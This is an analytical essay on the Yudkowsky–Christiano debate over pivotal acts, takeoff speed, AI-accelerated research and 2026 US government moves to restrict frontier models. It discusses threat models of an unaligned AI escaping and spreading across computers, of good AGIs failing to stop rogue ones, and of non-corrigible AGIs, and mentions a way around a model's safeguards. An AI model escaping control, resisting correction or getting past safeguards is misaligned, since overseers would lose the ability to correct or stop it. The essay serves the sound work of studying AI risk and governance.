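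Using up free energy mainly slows an unaligned AI down. Suppose one escapes onto 1,000 computers and spreads by breaking into others. If most computers have holes it can exploit and the number it controls doubles every week, it controls about a million computers after ten weeks. If aligned AIs have already found and patched most of the holes, so that the number grows by only 10 percent a week, it controls about 2,600. The patches don't stop the AI, but they give people much longer to notice it. An unaligned AI also earns less from trading in financial markets if other AIs already make the same trades, and it can't rent processors that somebody else is using.

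Christiano's second disagreement applies similar reasoning to nanotechnology. By the time an AI can use it to overpower everyone, he expects other AI systems either to have killed people in "more boring ways" or to have radically advanced human research. He thinks Yudkowsky imagines an extraordinarily powerful AI arriving in something like today's world, when it would arrive in a world full of slightly weaker ones. This argument depends on the other systems being only slightly weaker, because aligned systems can only use up opportunities they can find, and an AI far ahead of them would still find plenty.

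### Useful first, then dangerous

All this requires AI to become useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and Christiano argues in his 7th disagreement that it will. He expects AI to be able to generate ideas, recognize problems with them and propose changes, at least in a small way, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can, he thinks it will also be able to "greatly accelerate" alignment research. He concedes that this doesn't eliminate the problem. He is responding to the argument that once AI starts improving itself, it will soon become lethal while alignment makes no progress.

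But speeding up capabilities and alignment research equally isn't enough, because it doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose that at the old pace a lethal system is six years away and a reliable alignment method is ten. If AI doubles the pace of both, the system arrives after three years and the method after five, so the method is two years late instead of four. For it to arrive in time, alignment research would have to go more than 3.3 times as fast as before while capabilities research only doubled its pace.

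Christiano doesn't claim that it does. He may also be right that alignment gets more help because developers can train AI for research, an argument he makes about research and persuasion in his 25th disagreement. But his alternative depends on the size of the difference, which he doesn't estimate.

### The critic who hadn't published

A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment work commented under Christiano's reply that they had privately listed their own disagreements when Yudkowsky's essay came out, and that much of their list matched Christiano's list. Both lists questioned whether a pivotal act by an aligned AI was the only way to stop others from building unaligned ones.

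Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" He asked whether people had worried about how others would receive their disagreement until Christiano spoke first. He said that people should talk, especially if they thought they had solutions.

The student's main reason was that turning the notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of effort. Next, without a known name, they feared looking like a self-impressed newcomer, and they expected somebody more established to write a better reply. Last, the list had made them angry, and they didn't want to sound angry. Other commenters blamed Yudkowsky's tone. One wrote that when a respected member of the community says everybody else's attempts are useless, people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add "noise" or look stupid.

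Two people arrived at these objections separately, which is mild evidence that the objections are right, though both people belonged to a small community whose members had read much the same material. The exchange matters more for point 7, where Yudkowsky treats the lack of a named pivotal weak act as a sign that none exists. If a critic kept a written list of objections private for reasons like these, someone with an idea for a weak act might have done the same, even if the idea was neither dangerous nor shocking.

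### What five partial measures achieve

Christiano doesn't put numbers on his alternative, but an invented example shows what it could achieve. Suppose an unaligned AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying the world each year. If five measures, such as better alignment methods, better computer security and stricter rules for developers, each independently cut this risk by 30 percent, it falls to 20 × 0.7⁵, or about 3.4 percent a year.

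| Situation | Risk per year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| Five independent measures | 3.4% | 29% | 82% |
| Five measures that all stop the same cases | 14% | 78% | 99.9% |

Over ten years, the chance of survival rises from 11 percent to 71 percent, although no single measure cuts the risk by more than about a third. This is the best argument for Christiano's view. A company that refused to work on anything less than a pivotal act would have given up most of this improvement.

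Yudkowsky would still have reason to call it a failure, because the measures have reduced the risk without ending it. A 29 percent risk over ten years becomes 82 percent over fifty at the same rate. He would accept an AI with a nearly even chance of killing more than a billion people, but only if it performed the pivotal task, which would end the danger. The 29 percent risk meets that standard only if something ends the danger by the tenth year.

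He would also dispute the numbers. The measures may not be independent, because an AI clever enough to get past one might get past the rest. If all five stop exactly the same cases, they are no better than one, and the ten-year risk is 78 percent. He would also put the starting risk far above 20 percent a year. At 99 percent a year, five independent measures would leave a risk of 17 percent a year, or 84 percent over ten years.

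### Whether small steps can keep up

The fifty-year figure holds only if people stop after five measures. Eli Tyre, another LessWrong user, suggested that they could keep gaining "more time or more safety" a little at a time. Tyre compared this to "escape velocity" in life extension, the idea that people don't need one complete cure for ageing if medicine adds more than a year to their remaining lives every year.

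In the example, suppose the world starts with no measures and adds one each year. The yearly risk is 20 percent at first, then 14, then 9.8, and keeps falling towards zero. The chance of a catastrophe over all future years is then about 51 percent, with most of the danger in the first five years. That is a terrible risk, but the danger does come to an end without any single act ending it.

Now suppose the underlying risk also grows by 43 percent a year as AI improves. Each new measure only cancels that year's increase, so the risk stays at 20 percent a year. If the underlying risk grows any faster, the annual risk rises despite the new measures.

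Tyre drew the same conclusion without the numbers. Tyre argued that small steps can work if takeoff is soft (gradual), but that a hard takeoff requires severe interventions that either prevent anyone from deploying an AGI or are enough to counter a superintelligence. Another LessWrong commenter thought that improving institutions isn't a workable route to safety if less than about three years pass between AI that can make institutions much more competent and AI that can kill everyone. The commenter's reason was that large institutions can hardly change faster than that, even with AI's help.

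A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the list raised the same issue, writing that many alignment researchers hadn't focused on pivotal acts because they expected a slow takeoff, in which nobody would need a single sudden act. On this view, no project gets a vast lead, and smaller disasters give plenty of warning. The "pivotal act" is then divided among many people, who keep the projects with aligned AI ahead of the others, catch failures early, and carry on until good alignment practice has spread everywhere. A developer in that world should get better at overseeing the systems it already has instead of building an AGI to stop everybody else.

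The commenter granted that a developer who somehow got very far ahead should perform a pivotal act, but called this an unlikely edge case. Someone else doubted that it was so unlikely, since Christiano had put the chance of a fast takeoff at around 30 percent. The commenter replied that a takeoff Christiano would call "fast" needn't involve a jump big enough to make a pivotal act possible, but accepted that researchers in one survey had given such scenarios a probability of at least 10 percent. At 10 percent, it is reasonable not to build the main plan around these scenarios, but having no plan for them at all is harder to defend when being wrong would kill everyone.

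Kosoy finds a "fast-ish" takeoff fairly plausible for two reasons. First, Kosoy thinks current AI lacks several key properties of human thinking and that each will take a real breakthrough, so progress will come in spurts. This also makes Kosoy expect AGI later than either man does. Second, AI might become good at improving itself before it becomes good at most other things.

To show what that would look like, Kosoy adapts a model Christiano used. If *x* is the level of AI, Christiano's curve follows d*x*/d*t* = *x*², so the more advanced AI is, the faster it improves. The solution is *x* = 1/(*T* − *t*), which rises smoothly and becomes infinite at time *T*. Kosoy proposes that there are two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in ordinary ways and one for AI built specifically to improve itself, and that actual progress follows whichever is higher.

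Suppose the curve for ordinary AI is 1/(10 − *t*), with *t* in years, and the curve for self-improving AI is 0.2/(6 − *t*). Self-improving AI starts at a third of the ordinary level, so it looks unimpressive for years. The curves meet in year 5 at a level of 0.2. The level of the best AI doesn't jump then, but its growth rate rises fivefold, and the explosion is one year away instead of five. Somebody who had watched only that level would have seen smooth progress and planned for five more years of small measures, when only one remained.

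Christiano rejects the idea of such a threshold in his fourth disagreement. He expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do and to get better at this gradually. But his alternative also depends on how soon this happens. In the comments under his reply, he guessed a 15 percent chance of a singularity (roughly, runaway technological change) by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040, and he asked whether shorter timelines should change any of his disagreements. A commenter answered that most of them would still hold, but that somebody who put the chance by 2030 at 50 percent should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments and less benefit from policy and coordination.

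Christiano's one-in-three estimate from November 2026 concerns an AI able to overthrow the government, which isn't quite the same as a singularity. But by the commenter's reasoning, he should now be less confident in gradual measures than he was in 2022.

### Opportunities that defenders would leave unused

Even in a slow takeoff, people with aligned AI might not use up the free energy. Christiano has argued elsewhere that they could generally copy whatever an unaligned AI would do to gain influence, but a commenter under his reply pointed out that they often wouldn't want to.

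People may not trust their own AI enough to use it for defence. To secure a country's nuclear weapons against a hostile AI, they might have to let their own AI into the control systems, and they could reasonably refuse. The best defence might also be illegal or horrifying. If the only protection against self-replicating machines were other self-replicating machines, released across every border and harmful to wildlife, the commenter doubted that anybody would release them, whereas an out-of-control AI would have no such scruples.

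Some attacks also aim at things that no person wants. Nobody would compete with an AI to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, so defenders can't use up that opportunity by taking it first. They have to prevent the attack instead, which may be much harder than carrying it out, just as protecting a power grid may be harder than destroying one.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, generalises these worries, arguing that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Besides trust and the balance between attack and defence, he cites limited resources and the need to prevent bad AGIs from existing at all. He thinks better computer security, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to be enough. He considers the remaining options extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from creating an AGI, building an enormous defence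 system, or relying on friendly AGIs that aren't "corrigible", meaning that they wouldn't let people correct them or switch them off.

If Byrnes is right, Christiano's contributions can postpone the need for something like a pivotal act but can't replace it. Byrnes's argument is strongest against the claim about free energy. It applies less to the other two, since a demonstration or a better alignment method can prevent a bad AGI from existing, so that nobody has to fight it.

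Some contributions may also do harm. lc's 2026 review listed much the same benefits as Christiano, plus better public debate. A commenter objected that many of these benefits cancel out. This could happen in several ways. An AI that finds security holes for defenders can also find them for attackers. A dramatic demonstration of what AI can do may worry legislators but also excite investors. Alignment research that makes models more reliable also makes them more profitable, which brings in money for the next, more dangerous model. If the commenter is right, some of the five measures in the example would cut the risk by much less than 30 percent, and one or two might raise it.

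### Has alignment research sped up as much?

In his 7th disagreement, Christiano used a doubling of the pace of AI research as his marker. METR has now found a speed-up of about that size at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October, examining internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

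The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain why Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at 80 percent, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the researchers say that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

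Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speed-up in model progress implies a much larger one for researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, the whole speed-up has to come from better algorithms. If compute used to account for a third of the progress, algorithms must now improve 2.5 times as fast, and if it accounted for half, three times as fast.

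Researchers also need compute for experiments, so extra labour has diminishing returns. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally and output grows with the square root of labour, so a company needs four to nine times as much labour to find better algorithms two to three times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate for today to about ten times as much labour. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

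Under the same model, alignment research could gain more than capabilities research if it depends more on labour. One commenter under lc's review said that safety research tends to need much less compute, so automated researchers can make more attempts on the same budget. Suppose AI multiplies labour by nine. Capabilities research, where output grows with labour to the power 0.5, then goes three times as fast. If the power for alignment research is 0.8, it goes 5.8 times as fast, which would be more than enough in the earlier example.

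That assumes AI is equally good at both kinds of work. If it only triples the useful labour in alignment, alignment research goes 2.4 times as fast and falls behind. Kosoy gives a reason to expect this. Developers may find it much easier to write down precise goals, and so produce training data, for AI research than for alignment research. Habryka thinks the important alignment work is hard to check, which is another reason to expect AI to help less with it.

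There is no agreed measure of alignment progress to compare with METR's estimate, and the evidence from Anthropic isn't encouraging. The company rated the risk from misalignment higher in August than in its previous report, and METR attributed the low risk of catastrophe mainly to the models' limited abilities. If alignment research had sped up as much as capabilities research, one would hope to see developers relying more on their alignment methods as models improved. A LessWrong commenter instead read the company's reports as showing less assurance with each generation of models. This evidence is indirect, since alignment research could have made great progress while the problem grew harder even faster. But it doesn't support the hope that alignment research has gained more from AI than capabilities research has.

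The evidence so far favours Christiano on the shape of takeoff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks this reading fails once Anthropic's internal models are included, and that progress then looks like a general acceleration. AI is helping people do research, as Christiano expected, and no one has seen a single system suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else.

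The evidence on speed fits Christiano's view much less well. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that time. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress that the company sustained before AI contributed much, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

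A takeoff can be smooth and still be too fast for small measures to keep up. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Alignment researchers inside the company may get some of that extra time, but legislators don't. If AI progress doubles in speed, a law that takes two years to pass comes into force after four years' worth of progress at the old rate.

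## Christiano's political objection and the case for government action

Christiano thinks legislation, though slow, has a better chance than a pivotal act. In his sixth disagreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says that many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses require an AI company to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he also calls "overwhelming hard power". The company would then use it to impose a fairly limited policy, such as restricting who can have powerful computers. But a company that could impose that policy on the whole world could impose any other. Existing states would therefore see the company as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thinks they would be right.

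Yudkowsky has granted that machines able to melt every GPU farm could probably melt other things too. A government that found a company building such machines couldn't tell whether the company meant to stop at GPUs. A promise to stop there wouldn't help much, since nobody could enforce it afterwards.

Christiano adds that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, how strongly and effectively governments would respond, and how "toxic" such a plan is. Governments would have to respond before a company gains a decisive strategic advantage, because by definition they could not stop it afterward. Much therefore depends on whether the company can keep its plan secret. If 500 people know about it and each has a 0.5 percent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one of them talks is about 92 percent. With 20 people, it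 is about 10 percent. Today's leading AI projects involve far more than 20 people, though fewer may need to know as AI takes over more of the work.

The rest of the disagreement is about the alternative, ordinary policy work. Christiano thinks that anyone who would rather seek a decisive strategic advantage needs extreme confidence about the details of politics, especially since Yudkowsky himself expects the attempt to build a powerful enough AI to destroy the world. Someone who knew much more about government than Christiano might be justified in that confidence, but Christiano sees no sign that Yudkowsky is. He concedes that the policy change would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he considers it much more likely than Yudkowsky considers survival.

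Yudkowsky could answer that Christiano shares much of his pessimism. Christiano calls a ban on powerful AI a difficult policy problem. He also says that in 2019 he was "50-50" on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and that COVID lowered his confidence further. But his argument holds even if governments will probably fail, as long as their failure is not almost certain.

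### Two probabilities from two people

Christiano's last comparison is between his own probability that policy works and Yudkowsky's probability that anyone survives. But any estimate of the overall chance of survival already includes survival through good policy. If successful policy guaranteed survival, nobody could consistently think policy success more likely than survival. So the comparison shows that Yudkowsky's survival odds are too low if Christiano is right about policy and successful policy usually leads to survival. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky has chosen the worse route by his own estimates.

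Choosing between the routes requires estimating the chance that each succeeds. As an invented example, suppose someone gives worldwide limits on powerful computers a 5 percent chance, and thinks such limits would buy enough time to solve alignment in half of those cases. The policy route then has a 2.5 percent chance of leading to survival. The same person gives a leading company a 1 percent chance of aligning a powerful AI before its rivals catch up, and a 50 percent chance of then carrying out the pivotal act. That route has a 0.5 percent chance of leading to survival, one-fifth that of the policy route. If the other estimates stay the same, the pivotal act is the better choice only when the chance of getting the limits is below 1 percent, and being that sure the limits will fail is what Christiano means by extreme confidence.

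The two routes aren't independent either. A slow takeoff with clear warnings would help both, and a fast one would hurt both, so they may tend to succeed or fail together. If so, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than the roughly 3 percent it would be if they were independent. They can also interfere with each other. If governments learn that a company is preparing a pivotal act, they may trust AI companies and one another less, which would make a treaty harder to reach. Or one government may seize the company, which would be government action but would leave a single state with the AI and the temptation to use it.

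### Whether a worldwide policy is any gentler

Yudkowsky gave his answer on enforcement in an exchange with the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who wrote *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. Critch accepts point 7 and rejects only the plan for one institution to act alone, partly because he thinks even the intention would frighten other companies into racing. He thinks it would be safer for many states and companies to try to build his "AI immune system" together, though he doesn't predict that they will succeed.

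One LessWrong commenter objected that "safer" is ambiguous here. Extra steps and participants make a project less likely to cause a disaster, but they may also make it too slow to prevent one. The commenter gave the example of American regulators who restricted COVID tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm that bad tests could do but left the country short of tests.

Yudkowsky's own objection was that the immune system sounds less scary only because it is vague. He asked Critch to fill in the details by describing the "world global dictatorship" that would run the pulse emitters, the devices that disable suspect computers. He also asked whether AI drones would kill the political leaders who objected, so as to spare civilians, and who would control the drones.

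Other commenters raised practical problems with Critch's example. One thought that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would need an explosive warhead, which would make the immune system a network of missiles aimed at computers. A system based in the United States could then fire on a data centre in China or Russia that it had mistakenly identified as running a rogue AI. Another argued that software able to recognize rogue AI would have to take in huge amounts of data and accept constant updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it and disable the alarm. Critch had asked readers to assume the example would work, because his subject was who should act, but a government would ask about these problems first.

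Yudkowsky is right that a worldwide limit on computing needs enforcement, and that people who propose one often leave this part out. But enforcement doesn't necessarily require a world dictatorship. International inspectors visit nuclear sites in most countries without a world government behind them. That system isn't entirely peaceful, though. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that inspectors had been visiting.

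The less hardware a lethal system needs, the more intrusive the enforcement has to be. If it takes 100,000 advanced processors, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. If better algorithms halve the requirement every year, it falls to about 100 processors after ten years, and inspectors would have to look inside ordinary office buildings. A policy that begins like nuclear inspection could therefore come to resemble what Yudkowsky describes, unless governments also slow research on algorithms.

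Even so, his reply doesn't address Christiano's main point, which is about who would hold the power. If most governments agreed to limit computing, they would be relying on armies and police they already have, under rules they had helped to write. Only the holdouts would have reason to feel threatened, whereas a company with a decisive strategic advantage would threaten everyone.

### Persuasion and regulation with some help from AI

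This leaves a middle position, in which people do the persuading and regulating themselves, perhaps helped by narrow AI (systems good at one kind of task). Such systems might search satellite images for undeclared data centres, compare processor sales with the numbers owners report, or check inspection records for signs of cheating. People would still decide how to respond. None of this obviously requires an AI that could overpower anyone. Some of the DeepMind researchers also hope for this kind of cooperation.

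Yudkowsky argues in point 4 of his list that anything short of a worldwide halt only delays the danger, and a licensing law in one country doesn't bind developers in another. The rules would also have to last until somebody solved alignment. An agreement with a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 60 percent chance of collapsing within 30 years.

But the same is true of Yudkowsky's own example. If a company burned all GPUs, manufacturers could make more, so the company would have to keep burning them or keep control of the factories. He allows for this by counting the upkeep as part of the act's difficulty. A treaty's upkeep should be counted in the same way, and the two options should then be compared by how long people could maintain them. Yudkowsky has moved some way towards the political route, since MIRI now campaigns for an international halt.

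### What the US government did in 2026

When Yudkowsky wrote the list, nobody knew whether a major government would interfere with a leading AI company. The United States did in 2026, after saying it wouldn't require anything.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that the arrangement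 would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

Ten days later the government compelled Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*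 (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). By then OpenAI had also yielded to government pressure, confirming on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

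These events support Christiano on how strongly governments would respond. Officials took a company's best products off the market within hours, over what the company considered a trivial problem. They would presumably react far more strongly to a company about to gain power over the state. The events also weaken a premise of point 7, where Yudkowsky says that people can't stop other developers because those developers are on roughly the same level. The US government was not on the same level as Anthropic, and it needed only a letter, not an AI, to get the products taken off the market.

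They are much weaker evidence about whether governments would respond *effectively*. The directive restricted who could use the two models but didn't require Anthropic to delete them or stop training their successors. The order of 2 June has a similar limit. Its review period begins only when a developer plans to share a model with others, and a company could do something drastic with a model it had never released. Both measures also addressed hacking, not an AI pursuing its own goals. A government that acts quickly against a security leak may be much less willing to slow down an industry it regards as a national asset.

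Its later steps were milder. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord isn't binding. Its first deadlines came on 3 December (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

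People outside the government also don't know exactly what its rules are. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, but the administration still hadn't published the framework by mid-October, so it was unclear even which models it covered. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that an administration can undo executive measures as easily as it makes them, and calls for legislation. Anthropic also says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process set out in law.

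### Three proposals before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

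| Proposal | Who would test models | Condition for release | Could regulators limit the growth of capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Model meets government safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approves the model first | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | No |

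The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the pivotal-act argument is about. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which would close the gap left by rules that apply only at release. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research, which might lead to a very fast takeoff.

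The draft has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Open-weight models have lately trailed the leading models by about four months on general ability. If that gap continued and an American company released a model on the day the act passed, an open-weight model would match it about 14 months before most of the rules applied.

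### Other countries and open weights

American officials could stop people from using Fable because Anthropic could switch off access to it. They can't do the same with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on such models, but only at certain chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious candidate, since running a very large model at scale takes a lot of processors. Even inside the United States, a series of rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, according to Thorlin (2026) in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

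Restrictions on American companies might make an international agreement harder. RANE warns that they could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. If China expected to take the lead, it would have less reason to accept limits of its own. But a government that has restrained its own companies can more credibly ask others to do the same, and nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger.

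The 5 percent chance of worldwide limits used earlier could come from three steps: a 50 percent chance that the United States adopts strict limits, a 20 percent chance that China joins if it does, and a 50 percent chance that the two can then hold everyone else to them. If the events of 2026 justify raising the chance of US adoption to 80 percent, the total rises only to 8 percent. Raising the chance that China joins to 50 percent instead would bring the total to 12.5 percent, but a letter from the Commerce Department can't make China more likely to join.

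## What "pivotal act" means, and how eight DeepMind researchers rated the claims

If the United States and China held every other country to strict limits on computing, the danger might end without anyone using an AGI to end it. Some people in this debate would call that a pivotal act and others wouldn't, because they use the term in at least four ways.

Yudkowsky defined the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He called an event pivotal if it would make a large difference a billion years later, for better or worse. An unaligned AI taking over the universe counted, but curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis didn't. Most people who used the word wanted to discuss ways of saving the world, but it also covered ways of destroying it, which are probably much easier to find. In November 2021 an editor changed the article, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that "pivotal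 act" covers only good acts that either save the world or make saving it far more likely.

In conversation, people had usually used "pivotal act" to mean a good act that ends the acute risk period. Yudkowsky's definition in the 2022 list is narrower, because the act must also use an aligned AGI. Critics often mean a sudden act by a small group. Critch read the term roughly this way before the list came out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he describes people who want one team with an aligned AGI to shut down every other project by force, though not necessarily with violence.

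Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, complains that many people take the term to mean something even cruder, "deploy AGI to take over the world". Mayer's own example of a pivotal act involves no central control, only "omniscient" machine-learning researchers, who presumably would know not to build a lethal system.

Three cases, each assumed to end the danger, help test the definitions. In the first, most of the world's governments negotiate a treaty over several years and enforce it without an AGI. In the second, good safety practice spreads from company to company until no developer is likely to build a lethal system. In the third, a company uses its AGI to burn every GPU on Earth, then any replacements that manufacturers make.

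| Definition | Treaty that works | Slow spread of good practice | GPU burner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any event that settles the outcome, good or bad | Borderline | No single event does | Yes |
| Good act that ends the acute risk period | Yes | Yes, if the whole process counts as one act | Yes |
| Large task done with an aligned AGI | No | No | Yes |
| Sudden act by a small group | No | No | Yes |

The treaty is borderline in the first row because Yudkowsky originally listed a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case, since it would buy time but somebody would still have to solve alignment. The GPU burner is the only case that meets all four definitions, which may be why critics picture something like it whenever they hear the term. Many readers now understand the idea through this example, though Yudkowsky never advocated it.

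### Raemon's complaint

Two days after the list appeared, the LessWrong user Raemon complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) that people were stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. Raemon had only started hearing the term in 2020, and it spread quickly once MIRI published its 2021 conversations. Most people seemed to have picked it up from context without reading the Arbital article.

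Yudkowsky had anticipated this and labelled the term "guarded", meaning that people would be tempted to stretch it and shouldn't. Suppose somebody builds a machine that only checks whether theorems are provable, then learns that this won't save the world. They may answer that the machine would advance mathematics, and that mathematics is useful for alignment research. Both claims are true, but many other things also advance mathematics, and one more is unlikely to change humanity's chances by much. Yudkowsky worried that people would raise money by talking about extinction, then spend it on comfortable research only remotely connected to that threat.

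His contrasting example is an AI that scans human researchers' brains and runs them as software. In one version, fifty researchers run at 10,000 times normal speed. If their makers were only three months ahead of everyone else, each researcher would have 2,500 years to work on alignment. This is pivotal under Arbital's definition even though it doesn't stop any rivals. It wouldn't count under the 2022 list until the researchers had found an answer and somebody had used it to prevent others from building a lethal AI, so the list's definition is narrower. The example isn't a pivotal *weak* act under either definition, though, because an AI that could invent this kind of brain scanning would hardly be harmless.

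To show how much an act must improve the odds to be pivotal, Yudkowsky imagines somebody dealing from a deck in which the first ace decides whether the outcome is good (red) or catastrophic (black). An act that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is very welcome but isn't pivotal. He doesn't specify a threshold between these two cases.

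Several measures of the kind Christiano describes can together improve the odds about as much as a pivotal act would, at least for ten years, although nobody would call any one of them pivotal. In the earlier example with a 20 percent yearly risk, one measure that cuts the risk by 30 percent raises the chance of surviving ten years from 11 to 22 percent. Five such measures raise it to 71 percent. Yudkowsky's warning is good advice for somebody deciding whether a piece of research is worth doing, but it is a worse guide to what might save the world, because it encourages people to dismiss each contribution without considering their combined effect.

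One commenter partly defended the people Raemon had criticized, arguing that a delay can be pivotal if somebody has a second plan that uses it. For instance, if a plan is certain to work as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, an act that secures those six years is enough. Without a second plan, the act has to provide as much time as people turn out to need. The commenter preferred acts that could do this, because predictions that people will do something very new within a fixed number of years are often wrong. Raemon replied that the people stretching the term had no second plan, and that some had seemed surprised to hear they needed one.

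On this reading, whether an act is pivotal depends on more than the act itself. A ten-year treaty would be pivotal if alignment took eight more years, but only a delay if it took twelve.

Other readers disliked the term or the way Yudkowsky had tried to protect its meaning. One suggested "gigayear benefit" as a duller and safer name, because "pivotal act" sounds like something a journalist would make up. Another gave up on the Arbital article soon after opening it at Raemon's urging, objecting that Yudkowsky couldn't declare a use of his own term discourteous. This reader also suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage Yudkowsky described were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Raemon thought this was an overreaction, since Yudkowsky had coined the term and people who argue with him need to know what he means by it.

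### A tidier problem that may be harder

In the most substantial objection under Raemon's post, a commenter argued that people should stop using the term "pivotal act". The commenter called it a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. In the commenter's view, reducing the risk from AI is a vague and complicated task. Designing nanomachines that destroy GPUs is a much clearer one, and so more appealing, but it may be harder to carry out. The commenter also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

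The commenter thought that AI safety, like the safety of a nuclear power plant, comes mostly from many ordinary precautions, arranged so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. Heroic firefighters might still save a plant in an emergency, and commandos who stormed the control room at Chernobyl in time could have prevented that disaster.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thought these arguments were far too general. He argued that even if most complicated problems have no single dramatic solution, AGI could still be an exception, and people who relied on the rule would then die. He expected AGI to destroy the world by default, and he didn't think events could lead smoothly from 2022 to a good future unless somebody deliberately did something major. He also thought humanity would need new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

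The commenter answered that the path could change gradually. As AI systems become more powerful, developers may have more commercial reason to align them, since aligned systems may work better. Pressures like this could add up without any event that people recognized as important at the time, though the commenter didn't claim that this commercial incentive would be enough.

Bensinger is right that a rule about complicated problems can't settle this. The power plant analogy also doesn't fit the part of the problem that worries Yudkowsky most. A careful AI developer can still die because of a careless rival, while a well-run plant's precautions still work when an owner in another country is careless. Gradual pressures would have to reach even the most careless developer able to build a lethal system, and commercial incentives might not do so in time.

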